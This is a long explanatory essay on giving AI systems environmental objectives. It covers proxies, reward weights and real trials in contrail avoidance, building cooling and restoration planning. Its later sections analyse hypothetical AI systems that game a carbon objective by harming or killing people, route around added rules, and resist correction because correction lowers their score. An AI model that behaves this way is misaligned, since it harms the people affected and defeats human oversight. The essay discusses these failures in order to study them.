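# AI for environmental repair and the risk that an environmental goal harms people or nature

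## What it means to give a machine an environmental goal

Conservationists already use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor wildlife, engineers use it to steer wind turbines, and researchers have trained experimental programs to choose climate policies in simulated economies. Supporters expect much more, including faster cuts in emissions and better care of damaged ecosystems. Some people worry that a capable system told to heal the planet might treat human activity, or human beings, as the thing to remove. Whether the hope or the worry is reasonable depends a good deal on the machine's exact goal, and a request like "restore the climate" leaves almost all of that goal unspecified.

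### From a request to an objective

Before a conventional program can act on "restore the climate", someone has to choose a measure, a baseline, a time horizon, a set of allowed actions and a rule for trade-offs.

Carbon dioxide in the air is the obvious measure. The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) puts the global average for 2025 at 426.8 parts per million (ppm), or 153% of the level in 1750. Returning to the 1750 level of about 280 ppm would mean removing roughly 147 ppm. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) treats 350 ppm as the safe level, which would mean removing about half as much. PIK's *Planetary Boundaries*, a guide to the institute's framework, explains why the figure isn't 280: a "virgin" planet would also have no farmland, and a return to that is impossible. A target of 280 ppm doesn't include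 this reasoning, and a baseline of untouched nature, taken literally, would exclude the fields that feed people.

The other choices are easier to see in a system that somebody actually built. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained a program to manage two simplified simulations of the climate and the economy. In the smaller one, three numbers describe the whole world: atmospheric carbon, yearly economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. At each step the program can promote clean energy through taxes or subsidies, slow the economy's basic growth rate, do both, or do nothing. It then receives a score, r, and learns by trial and error (a method called reinforcement learning) to make this sum as large as possible:

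G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth 37% of the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, it is worth less than 0.003%, so a disaster that far away barely affects the program's choices. This matters for the climate because it changes slowly. In the larger simulation, the half-trained program often did nothing between years 20 and 60. The results looked fine for decades, but the simulation crossed the carbon limit some time after year 100. Strnad and colleagues ran the simulation for up to 500 years because paths that seemed to have settled sometimes crossed a limit much later.

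The program is safer because it can choose from only a limited set of actions. None of them lets it hurt anyone directly, and the worst it can do is mistime a tax or hold back growth for too long. A program with more actions available needs an objective that rules out more harmful ones.

The smaller simulation sets limits of at most 345 gigatonnes on its carbon variable and at least $40 trillion a year on output. Strnad and colleagues tried two scoring rules, both fair readings of "stay sustainable". The survival rule gave a point for every step inside both limits, and the distance rule gave more points the further the world was from them. Under the distance rule, the trained program always headed for a clean-energy economy. Under the survival rule, it sometimes did that and sometimes settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the limits, which it had to keep correcting indefinitely.

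Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is hopeless to try to write a better rule that includes everything that matters. According to a 2020 Quanta Magazine article, he argues that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

### The terms

Researchers have names for the parts of this problem, and the names are worth keeping apart.

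- An objective is the quantity or goal that people build, train or tell a system to pursue, such as a lower concentration of carbon dioxide.
- A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want: atmospheric carbon for a healthy planet.
- An optimiser searches among possible actions for those that score best on its objective. A program that compares ten thousand planting plans and returns the one that stores the most carbon is an optimiser.
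- A reward function is the rule that gives a learning agent a score for each state or action, for instance one point for every simulated year below 350 ppm.
- A constraint is a limit that a plan may not cross however well it scores: no plan may cut a region's food supply below what its people need.
- A side effect is a change the system causes that its objective neither rewards nor penalises. Extra trees on farmland can displace lapwings, which nest on the ground, because predation increases, as *What evidence exists on how biodiversity is affected* (2025) notes.
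- Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it. A system scored on the readings of a pollution sensor could move the sensor upwind.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. A proxy fails this test if even one plan beats another on the proxy but does worse on what people wanted. An environmental proxy can therefore track the real aim across most plans and still be hackable, and a strong optimiser may well find the exceptions.

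### Predictors, controllers and agents that take instructions

A predictor estimates, for example, where a species lives or how much it will rain, and a person decides what to do. Its objective is accuracy, so it has no plan for the environment that could be wrong, but its output can still have practical effects. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) points out in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that AI-based wildlife monitoring alters land use, enforcement and surveillance.

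A controller or learning agent acts on a numerical score. Strnad's program is a learning agent that acts inside a simulation. Pérez-Ortiz gives a wind farm as a case that suits this approach, because the aim is to maximise energy output, the system has stable boundaries, and anyone can measure success. Climate policy and conservation are "wicked" problems by comparison, with contested aims and no safe way to learn by trial and error.

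A language-model agent is a model of the kind behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it search, write code, send messages or spend money. It takes its instructions in words. Developers use numerical rewards to train such models, but a user who types "cut our emissions" supplies no score, no baseline and often no limits. The model fills these gaps from the wording and from its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to choose in certain ways, which may differ from its stated values. This seems better than a reward function in one way, because the model's training text contains a great deal about what people would never accept in the name of the climate, which a three-variable simulation lacks. It also seems worse, because nobody can find the objective by reading the code.

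### "Repair" has no single measure

Carbon dioxide is only one possible target for the machine. Globaia's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an interactive display of the year's readings, lists carbon dioxide at 426 ppm, forest cover at 64% of its original extent, extinctions at 100 per million species-years, and human use of plant growth at 21%. There is no natural way to weigh a change in one of these measures against a change in another.

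Each of these measures also leaves something out. The carbon dioxide figure is an average for the whole atmosphere and does not measure the living things below it. Species richness, the number of species in a place, rises when a new weed arrives. Forest cover depends on what counts as forest. PIK's indicator counts original forest that is still standing, but a simple count of trees would score a plantation as highly as original forest. Plantations hold about 71% as many species as natural vegetation, according to a meta-analysis of 287 studies cited in *Reconciling crop production, climate action and nature conservation in Europe* (2025).

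Ecosystem integrity, roughly whether a living system still works as it should, is perhaps closest to what people mean by repair, and it is the hardest to measure. Specialists have changed the proxy they use for it. An older table of boundaries published by idw, a German science news service, used the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which estimates how much of an area's original wildlife remains. The 2026 reading uses the share of plant growth that people appropriate. That number improves whenever people harvest less, so it would improve even if they harvested less because of a famine.

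The measures can also conflict, and trees planted on natural grassland are the best-documented case. Parr, te Beest and Stevens (2024), in *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread*, found that tree planting threatens vast areas of Africa that were never forest. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that they found 70.1 million hectares, or 52.5% of the tree-planting projects, in unsuitable landscapes such as savanna, an area larger than France. Parr explains on the website of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute (ECI) that people misclassify savanna as forest and then conclude that it needs trees, even though more trees threaten its survival.

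Tree planting can also store little additional carbon. In the University of Liverpool's *‘Misguided’ reforestation programmes could threaten vast areas of tropical grasslands* (2024), Stevens expects "negligible sequestration benefits" from inadequately assessed projects. *Impacts of pine plantations on carbon stocks of páramo sites* (2021) found that pines planted in the páramo, the high Andean grassland, of southern Ecuador stored more carbon above ground than the grass did, but most sites lost carbon from the soil, which became compacted and more acidic. A system that measured only the trees would have recorded a success. Fire can also release the carbon in a pine more easily than the carbon in soil. Choosing native trees doesn't necessarily help. *Social–ecological landscape patterns predict woody encroachment from native tree plantings* (2018) found that they too can spread from plantings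 and add to the loss of grassland.

People with a tree-planting target did all this without AI, and nothing in that target would stop an AI optimiser from planting on savanna too.

A carbon goal need not conflict with the needs of people or nature. In Baringo, Kenya, invasive *Prosopis* trees raised soil carbon but suppressed the grasses that herders need. Thirty years of grassland restoration in the same region also raised soil carbon, by 1.4% a year, and brought the grasses back to the levels of pristine land, although plant diversity stayed low, according to *Restoration of degraded grasslands, but not invasion by Prosopis juliflora, avoids trade-offs* (2020). In Brazil's Cerrado, a savanna region very rich in species, *Identifying hotspots for ecosystem restoration across heterogeneous tropical savannah-dominated regions* estimates average gains of 58 tonnes of biomass per hectare from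 restored savanna and 130 from restored woodland or forest. A machine scored on biomass would tend to choose woodland over savanna wherever both could grow. The researchers instead favour restoring all the vegetation types, including grassland, which can both store carbon and support biodiversity.

### Planetary boundaries and social foundations

Another approach is to replace the single target with a set of limits. Planetary boundaries are estimated limits on human pressure for nine processes that affect the Earth system's stability, including climate change, freshwater change, ocean acidification and the loss of biosphere integrity. Each is measured by one or more control variables, and PIK acknowledges that some of these are themselves proxies. The extinction rate, for example, is used as a proxy for genetic diversity.

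A planetary boundary is a judgement about risk, and usually not a point at which abrupt change begins. For carbon dioxide, the scientific range of uncertainty runs from 350 to 450 ppm, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) sets the boundary at the cautious end, 350 ppm. Today's concentration is above the boundary but still within that range. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries.

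The limits on the human side are social foundations, minimum levels of welfare that a plan must not fall below. *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) draws the social and ecological limits as two rings, with an ecologically safe and socially just space between them. The inner ring covers twelve areas, including food, health, housing and political voice. In 2022, 35% of humanity fell short on the median social indicator, and the median ecological indicator was 96% beyond its boundary. The richest 20% of countries, with 15% of the world's people, cause more than 40% of the yearly ecological overshoot. The poorest 40% of countries, with 42% of the people, bear more than 60% of the social shortfall.

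The world is already outside both rings, so a machine cannot simply treat them as constraints. A planner that may never cross a boundary has no permissible plan when it starts beyond seven of them. Strnad and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every training run within their limits. Anyone starting from the real world has to decide how fast to return and who bears the burden, which brings back the trade-offs that the limits seemed to settle. Setting a deadline may not help either. Fanning and Raworth warn that getting carbon dioxide and extinction rates back within bounds by 2050 may be physically impossible, because the Earth system responds slowly.

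### Harm to people and harm to nature

Discussions of AI and the environment often fail to distinguish three harms that have different causes. One is that an ecological goal can harm people if it leaves out human welfare. In Russell's extreme example, a machine restores the carbon dioxide level by getting rid of the people who emit it. A milder example is a plan that lowers human use of plant growth by cutting harvests.

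Pursuing a narrow ecological proxy can harm nature, as happened with the pines on the páramo. Protecting people doesn't prevent this harm, since a plan could respect every social foundation and still cover a savanna with trees.

Goals that leave nature out, such as faster delivery or cheaper food, also harm it. This may be the most common of these harms, because most AI systems have no environmental goal. Pérez-Ortiz cites surveys of AI ethics guidelines in which only 16–26% of the documents explicitly address the environment or living things other than people. Removing environmental goals from machines would prevent the first kind of accident, in which pursuing an ecological target harms people, but it would not reduce this damage.

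People take four positions on these problems. Some see AI mainly as a tool for environmental repair; some fear that an environmental goal could turn a powerful machine against humanity; some want AI to serve the planet as well as people; and some think the danger comes from whoever sets the goal. They disagree about whether AI prevents more emissions than it causes, how much the choice of objective changes the outcome, what today's models do when a metric conflicts with nature or people, and whether anyone can make such objectives safer.

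## The case for AI as a tool of environmental repair

Many environmental problems persist partly because people can't see what is happening, predict what comes next, adjust complicated machinery fast enough, or invent what they need. Supporters of AI for environmental repair think it can help with all of these. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) made this case early. Its 22 authors came from universities and from DeepMind, Google AI and Microsoft Research, and included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

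Siddharth Singh, an AI expert at the International Energy Agency (IEA), told the news agency AFP that AI is a tool and therefore "an opportunity", and that the outcome depends on how people use it. Muser Press' *Behind AI's carbon footprint, a potential climate tool* (2026) carries the interview and reports an IEA estimate that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035, roughly what Indonesia uses in a year. Andrew Beebe, an investor, complains in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that people in clean energy have spent three years talking only about how much electricity AI needs.

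In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie and Chapman (2021) argue that reinforcement learning suits problems such as setting fishing quotas because it handles changing, uncertain environments. They add that it doesn't need huge amounts of data and can learn in the simulations ecologists already have.

### Monitoring

Climate TRACE tracks emissions around the world, using satellites and AI to spot greenhouse gases from individual oil and gas sites, mines and landfills. The software's objective is an accurate inventory, and it leaves any action to city governments and others who use the data. Co-founder Gavin McCormick told AFP that the project is "20 years more advanced because of AI" and that many cities can now make a climate plan because they have an inventory. The 20-year figure is his estimate, not a trial result, and the inventory reduces emissions only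 if people act on it.

Monitoring can also show whether a remedy works, such as a rule for avoiding contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft. *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis* (2023) describes software that matches contrails in satellite images to individual flights over the United States. The researchers used it to check a simple avoidance rule based on humidity forecasts. The rule would have cut the number of flight segments seen making contrails by a third. But 85% of the flights it rerouted would not have matched a contrail, so better forecasts would spare many aircraft an unnecessary detour.

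### Prediction

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) already uses AI forecasts alongside its physics-based models. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, told AFP that AI let the centre achieve in two years what would traditionally have taken ten. Better local forecasts of sun and wind help grid operators waste less renewable power. WattTime, a non-profit that McCormick also co-founded, helps companies schedule car and phone charging for hours when the electricity is cleaner.

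The best evidence that a forecast can change what people do comes from *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a randomised field trial with American Airlines. The trial ran from January to May 2025, mostly on night-time flights from the United States to Europe. Contrails may cause more of aviation's warming than any other single effect, and a small minority of flights cause most contrail warming, so modest changes of altitude or route could in theory prevent a large share of it.

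A machine-learning model estimated, for each point on a route, the probability that a satellite would later see a contrail there. The team multiplied this probability by the warming that a contrail at that place and hour typically causes. The warming estimate matters because contrails warm the planet at night but may cool it slightly by day. An objective that only counted contrails would also have rewarded removing the cooling ones.

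Flight-planning software then searched for the route with the lowest total cost:

cost = fuel + delays and other charges + $50 × contrail warming (in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent)

The trial covered flights forecast to cause at least ten tonnes of contrail warming. At $50 a tonne, the software would choose a detour to avoid ten tonnes only if it added no more than $500 to the flight's cost.

The software showed dispatchers, who share control of a flight with its pilots, one contrail-avoiding plan beside the ordinary ones. It couldn't reroute an aircraft itself. Taking part was voluntary, and dispatchers put safety first, efficiency second and contrails last.

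Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each of the 28 city pairs to the treatment or control group. It analysed the satellite images only after the trial ended, so that nobody could adjust the trial in response to early results. The contrail rate was 11.6% lower among the 1,232 treatment flights than among the 1,172 control flights. Dispatchers released the contrail-avoidance plan for only 190 of the treatment flights, and crews flew 112 of those as planned. On those 112 flights, the rate was 62% lower, with no detectable difference in fuel use.

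The 11.6% figure is more reliable than the other because flights were randomly assigned to the treatment group, while dispatchers chose which of those flights avoided contrails. Dispatchers told the team that they skipped the avoiding plans when they were busy, and storms can affect both their workload and contrail formation. Sankar and colleagues therefore also used their forecast to compare the avoiding flights with the ordinary plans for the same flights, and found a 49% reduction. The satellite also misses some contrails, so the true reduction may be smaller.

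### Control: what a weight on comfort does

Heating and cooling are a natural place to let a program take the controls. Space cooling alone uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, and energy use is easy to measure. The obvious difficulty is that the building must stay comfortable. The simplest objective puts both aims in one reward:

reward = −energy − w × discomfort

The weight w sets how much discomfort the program allows to save a unit of energy. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2 in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump and a family of five. They measured discomfort in degree-hours, so one hour at two degrees outside the comfortable range counts as two.

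Over a simulated fortnight, a controller that never heats uses no energy and causes 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort, an average of about seven degrees outside the range. A good controller keeps discomfort down to 6.5 degree-hours and uses 2.16 kilowatt-hours per square metre, which costs it 104 points on the researchers' scale. Applying the formula to these figures gives the following rewards:

| Weight w | Heating off | Heating on | Higher reward |
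|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −48 | −104 | off |
| 0.04 | −96 | −104 | off |
| 0.1 | −239 | −104 | on |
| 2 | −4,780 | −117 | on |

At any weight below about 0.043, "switch it off" earns more reward than the other policy. A program that leaves the family in the cold at such a weight is maximising its reward correctly, but someone set the weight too low.

A short planning horizon can make this worse. One of the controllers used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a physical model of the building. It looked only 24 hours ahead and still left the heating off at a weight of 0.07, although heating would have scored better over the whole fortnight (about −104, compared with about −168 without heating). Above a weight of roughly 0.4, increasing the weight added little comfort and used a good deal more energy. So the weight matters most in a fairly narrow range, and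 designers usually look for a suitable value by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

The alternative is to make comfort a constraint and minimise energy use within it. In the same simulation, this cut discomfort by a further 11–43% compared with the largest weight, but used 7% more energy with model predictive control and about 30% more with reinforcement learning. The house was still sometimes uncomfortable because it had no cooling and could start a run outside the comfortable range. No controller could therefore meet the constraint all the time, so in practice it acted as a very large weight.

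### Control: trials in real buildings

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in an occupied house in Indiana, for a month each. The programs could only change the thermostat setting. The reinforcement learner weighed electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour against discomfort at $3 per degree-hour, which the researchers had tuned by hand in simulations. With it, the heat pump used 20.9% less energy than with a constant thermostat setting, though the uncertainty is large because the test covered one house for one month (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 38.3%). It also kept the house cooler, and the researchers received three reports of discomfort.

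Model predictive control cut energy use by 18.1% and kept comfort acceptable. Every twelve hours, it adjusted the weight it gave to discomfort, searching for the lowest value at which its comfort model predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. These adjustments seem to have benefited the occupants more than the extra three percentage points of energy savings, which are well within the margin of error.

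DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane avoided using the weight. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) gave their program a reward of minus the energy used in each five-minute step. Shutting the plant down would have earned the highest reward, so every other requirement had to be set as a constraint. There were 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. At each step the program generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits and discarded any that it predicted would break the sensor limits. From the rest it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building's own control system made further safety checks, and staff could switch back to the ordinary controller.

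The team tested the program at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The program and Trane's existing controller ran each site's cooling plant on alternate days for about three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The program saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It broke the comfort and safety limits about as often as the existing controller.

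The limits were hard to write. A facility manager could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable situation beforehand, least of all in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permitted action, so the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

A more recent trial, in a working commercial data centre, went back to weights. Cooling typically takes 30–40% of a large data centre's energy. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a program set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units directly. For M cooling units and N temperature sensors, its reward was:

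r = r₀ − β₁ Σ fₘ³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(Tₙ − ρ)) − β₃ Σ oₘ − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(Lₘ − ρ′))

Here f is a fan's speed, which is cubed because a fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed, and o is how far a valve is open. T is the air temperature in front of the servers, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit. Each logarithm is close to zero when the temperature is well below its threshold (ρ or ρ′) and starts to climb just before the temperature reaches it, so the program loses reward if it lets the temperature get too close. The β terms are weights, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

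A commercial data centre can't risk overheating its servers, so the program learned from old operating records instead of experimenting on the live system. Over 2,000 hours of tests, it saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy and never broke a safety limit. Engineers advised on the thresholds, but no one approved individual changes.

These results are good but still few. A review cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning in buildings involved a real building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the DeepMind and Trane evidence as two live experiments, not a broad rollout. Google's often-repeated figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy dates from 2016, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to its lack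 of peer review and reproducibility.

There is also some evidence that correcting a program's unsafe actions before they take effect works better than adding penalties to its reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes one group that made such corrections to a program trained to imitate existing practice. This approach prevented far more overheating than the penalties did and still saved a substantial amount of power.

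### Discovery

An AI program for discovering battery or carbon-capture materials searches candidates for those with the best predicted property, such as how much carbon dioxide a solid can absorb. Its designers can add limits on stability, toxicity and cost, and chemists decide which candidates to make and test. If a prediction is wrong, the result is usually a failed experiment.

Using AI to invent cleaner technologies could matter more in the long run than a 10% saving on cooling, but the climate benefit is further off and harder to measure. For now, the case for it is based more on expectation than on trials. John Sterman, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Jennifer Turliuk, who runs the company Koru Labs, have studied AI's net effect on the climate. They think AI might help develop such technologies, but that even promising ones will take years to get from the laboratory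 to large-scale use, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*

### Choosing where to restore nature

Restoration money is scarce, so it matters where people spend it. Researchers first used the software CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence) to choose areas for protection. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) extended it to restoration.

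The software divides a region into cells. Each cell has a restoration cost, a set of species, and a disturbance score between 0 and 1 for human activities such as farming, roads and settlements. At each time step a small neural network ranks the cells and picks a fixed number of them. Restoring a cell sets its disturbance to zero, after which plants grow back and spread from neighbouring cells. The program learns to maximise a weighted sum:

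R = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_B × budget

The carbon score is the share of the region's lost carbon that has come back. The biodiversity score rises as more of each species' population lives in restored cells, and a critically endangered species counts 64 times as much as one of least concern. The budget score falls as the restored cells cost more.

The team compared five ways of weighting budget, carbon and biodiversity in 100 simulated regions with 500 invented species each. The budget weight was always 0.5, and every plan restored about 30% of the land. When the other 0.5 went entirely to carbon, stored carbon rose by 24%, and 30% of the species ended up at lower risk of extinction. Moving 0.1 of that weight to biodiversity raised the share of species at lower risk to more than 70%. If plans could sell only carbon credits, at a price that let the carbon-only plan break even,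 this plan would fall about 10% short of covering its costs. With no weight on carbon, stored carbon still rose by 11%, but the shortfall was about 50%.

A small weight on biodiversity changed most of the outcome here, whereas the small weight on comfort in the Brussels house had no effect. A weight's effect is hard to predict from its size without running the system.

The researchers then applied the method to real data on 3,789 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest, again restoring about 30% of the area:

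| Objective | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species left with no restored habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54–59 | 3–16 |
| Biodiversity only | 30–37 | 2–8 |

All three objectives also included cost. Only about a third of the cells in the carbon-only plan were also in the biodiversity-only plan.

This is still a simulation, and nobody has restored any land based on it. The team drew the species' growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random because measurements were missing, and it estimated costs from travel time, elevation and the value of crops. The model counts carbon above ground but not in the soil, so it would have missed the soil carbon lost under the Andean pine plantations. *Artificial Intelligence in Aquatic Biodiversity Research* notes that the output of such planning tools is still sensitive to subjective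 choices of weights, goals and cost assumptions. Planners using CAPTAIN still have to make these choices, but they can see what they would give up with each one.

CAPTAIN represents people only as a disturbance to remove or a cost to pay. In the simulated regions, towns and other places that can't be moved were safe because the team barred the program from choosing the most expensive 5% of cells. Nothing in the reward would protect those places without that rule. Silvestro and colleagues leave the final choice of sites to people, and say it should depend on things the model leaves out, including the interests and support of Indigenous and local communities.

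### Narrow goals, few actions and a person in charge

Supporters reasonably answer the fear that an environmental goal could lead an AI system to harm people by pointing to how limited these tools are. The contrail software proposes flight plans, the cooling programs adjust thermostats, fans and valves, and CAPTAIN ranks squares on a map. None of them can spend money, recruit help or act outside a short list of settings. When someone chooses a bad weight, the result is a cold house or a poor map, which people can notice and fix. Pappenberger likewise sees AI as "giving us superpowers", not as a replacement for people.

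Having a person in charge is probably the weakest part of this answer. In Zhan's data centre, people set the thresholds beforehand and the program then acted without approval, because having someone approve every change to every fan would defeat the purpose. The airline's dispatchers approved every plan, but they mostly chose the ordinary one. Sankar and colleagues call this low take-up a primary bottleneck and suggest better displays for dispatchers and pilots. An airline could also make the avoiding plan the default or take the choice away from dispatchers, and the gap between 11.6% and 62% would be a real argument for doing so.

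*A Comprehensive Overview of Technologies for Species and Habitat Monitoring and Conservation* distinguishes automation, in which software does a task such as sorting wildlife photographs, from autonomy, in which software supports decisions or takes them over. Developers are working on more autonomy. *LC-Opt*, a testing platform for data-centre cooling, lets researchers test reinforcement learning and AI agents on a simulation of a whole site, from the cooling towers to individual servers.

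Limits become harder to write as the number of possible actions grows. Luo and colleagues needed 83 limits for a program with twelve settings, and even after long discussions with the people who ran the buildings, they had to correct some during the trial. A language-model agent told to cut a company's emissions has no fixed list of settings and can come up with its own actions, so its developers can't check every possible action against a limit in advance.

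## The case that a planetary goal could turn a machine against people

Stuart Russell asks what could happen if a system far more capable than contrail software or a cooling program had an environmental goal and could choose how to pursue it. In his scenario, the machine does what its designers asked, and people die because the designers didn't mention them in the goal. The machine doesn't hate people and needn't be conscious.

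### Carbon dioxide and oxygen

In a 2019 New York Times article, which The Lowdown Blog reposted, Russell imagined a superintelligent system, meaning one that makes better decisions than people do, with the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. He asked what would happen if its solution was to reduce the human population to zero. Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* that Russell also discussed this scenario on BBC Radio 4. He said that if the designers ruled out killing, the system might reach zero people more slowly by persuading people to have fewer children.

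Russell gives his other example in an interview, NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. Its method uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. These deaths are a side effect of the chemical process, whereas in the carbon example killing people is how the machine reaches its goal.

Neither example quite works in detail. Removing everyone would stop human emissions, but it wouldn't remove the 147 ppm of carbon dioxide that people have already added, and the land and oceans would absorb only part of that over the following centuries. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would leave sea-level air with about as much oxygen as an airliner cabin, which most passengers tolerate for hours. Russell is illustrating a pattern, so he could just as well use a better plan or a larger loss of oxygen. Still, the most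 harmful plan isn't necessarily the most effective. The argument holds only if at least one harmful plan scores better than the plan people had in mind, and whether such a plan exists depends on the goal.

### What has to be true

The argument rests on four premises:

- The objective omits things that people value.
- The system searches widely enough to find plans that nobody thought to forbid.
- It can carry out such a plan on a large scale.
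- It resists correction, because correction would lower its score.

The premise that the goal leaves something out has the most support. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) doubts that objectives can be complete for systems that operate outside artificial settings such as Go, where the rules fully define winning and a move can't hurt a bystander.

People have the same difficulty with each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete. Contracts work anyway because people use law and custom to fill the gaps. A contractor who agrees to cut a factory's emissions knows not to burn the factory down, although no clause forbids it. A conventional optimiser lacks this background and has only its written objective to follow. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural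 Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that because nobody can write an objective completely, a gap in information can be enough to set a machine's incentives against its user's.

An omission does little harm if the system considers only a few familiar plans. Luo and colleagues' cooling program compared many options, but all of them were settings for a cooling plant. A system that can write software, design chemicals and hire contractors has much stranger options. This wide search also makes such a system useful, since a planner that proposed only existing ideas wouldn't help much with the climate.

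### Patching the objective

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. This is specification gaming by a system powerful enough to impose the result on everyone. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

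Russell's carbon example has the same structure. Suppose a system has found four plans and given each a carbon score out of 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Plan | Carbon score | Carbon alone | "Do not kill" added | "Do not reduce births" also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 100 | **chosen** | forbidden | forbidden |
| Persuade everyone to stop having children | 90 | – | **chosen** | forbidden |
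| Plant all grassland and pasture with fast-growing trees | 75 | – | – | **chosen** |
| Build clean energy and restore damaged forest | 60 | – | – | – |

Each new rule removes the top plan, and the system moves to the next one down. Even with both rules in place, it chooses the plantations instead of the clean-energy plan its designers wanted. The plantations kill nobody directly and prevent no births, but herders lose their land and the savanna loses its wildlife, because neither rule covers those harms.

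One more rule, protecting grassland, would fix this table. A real system would have far more than four plans, but adding rules could still work, depending largely on how broad they are. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans score higher than the good one. The designers would need 1,000 rules if each forbade a single plan, but if each forbade half of the remaining harmful plans, ten rules would leave about one.

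Broad rules can forbid too much. "Do not reduce births", read broadly, would forbid building schools for girls, because birth rates tend to fall when girls stay in school longer. "Do not kill", read broadly, would forbid most large construction projects, because some workers die on them. Reading the rules narrowly would avoid this problem but would allow the harmful plans again.

Patching also assumes that somebody sees the bad plan in time. People can correct the objective after a house goes cold, but not after the top plan in the table has succeeded.

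### When the harmful plan becomes the best one

The table scores each plan as if it were certain to work. A planner that accounts for possible failure would multiply each score by the plan's chance of success. If the clean-energy plan has an 80% chance, it is worth 48 points. A weak system might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, which would make that plan worth 0.1 points. If the other harmful plans are also beyond its power, the system will choose the clean-energy plan.

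If the system becomes more capable while its objective stays the same, the deadly plan becomes worth more than the clean-energy one once the system's chance of succeeding at killing everyone passes 48%. Its record up to that point would have looked excellent.

This is the main reason supporters and worriers can disagree about the same evidence. The trials in data centres and houses show that limited systems with few options behave well. They can't show how a system with the same sort of objective would behave if it had many more options, because the argument predicts good behaviour in the early cases too. This also makes it harder for the worriers to support their case, since a theory that predicts no visible trouble until very late is hard to test, and they need some other source of evidence for it.

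### A proof about omitted values

Some of that support is mathematical. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it is harmful to optimise an objective that leaves out part of what people care about.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and their satisfaction, given by a utility function U(s), rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the world has to satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute uses up some of those resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot is given an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It then keeps changing the world to raise its score on that objective, which either reaches a maximum or grows without limit.

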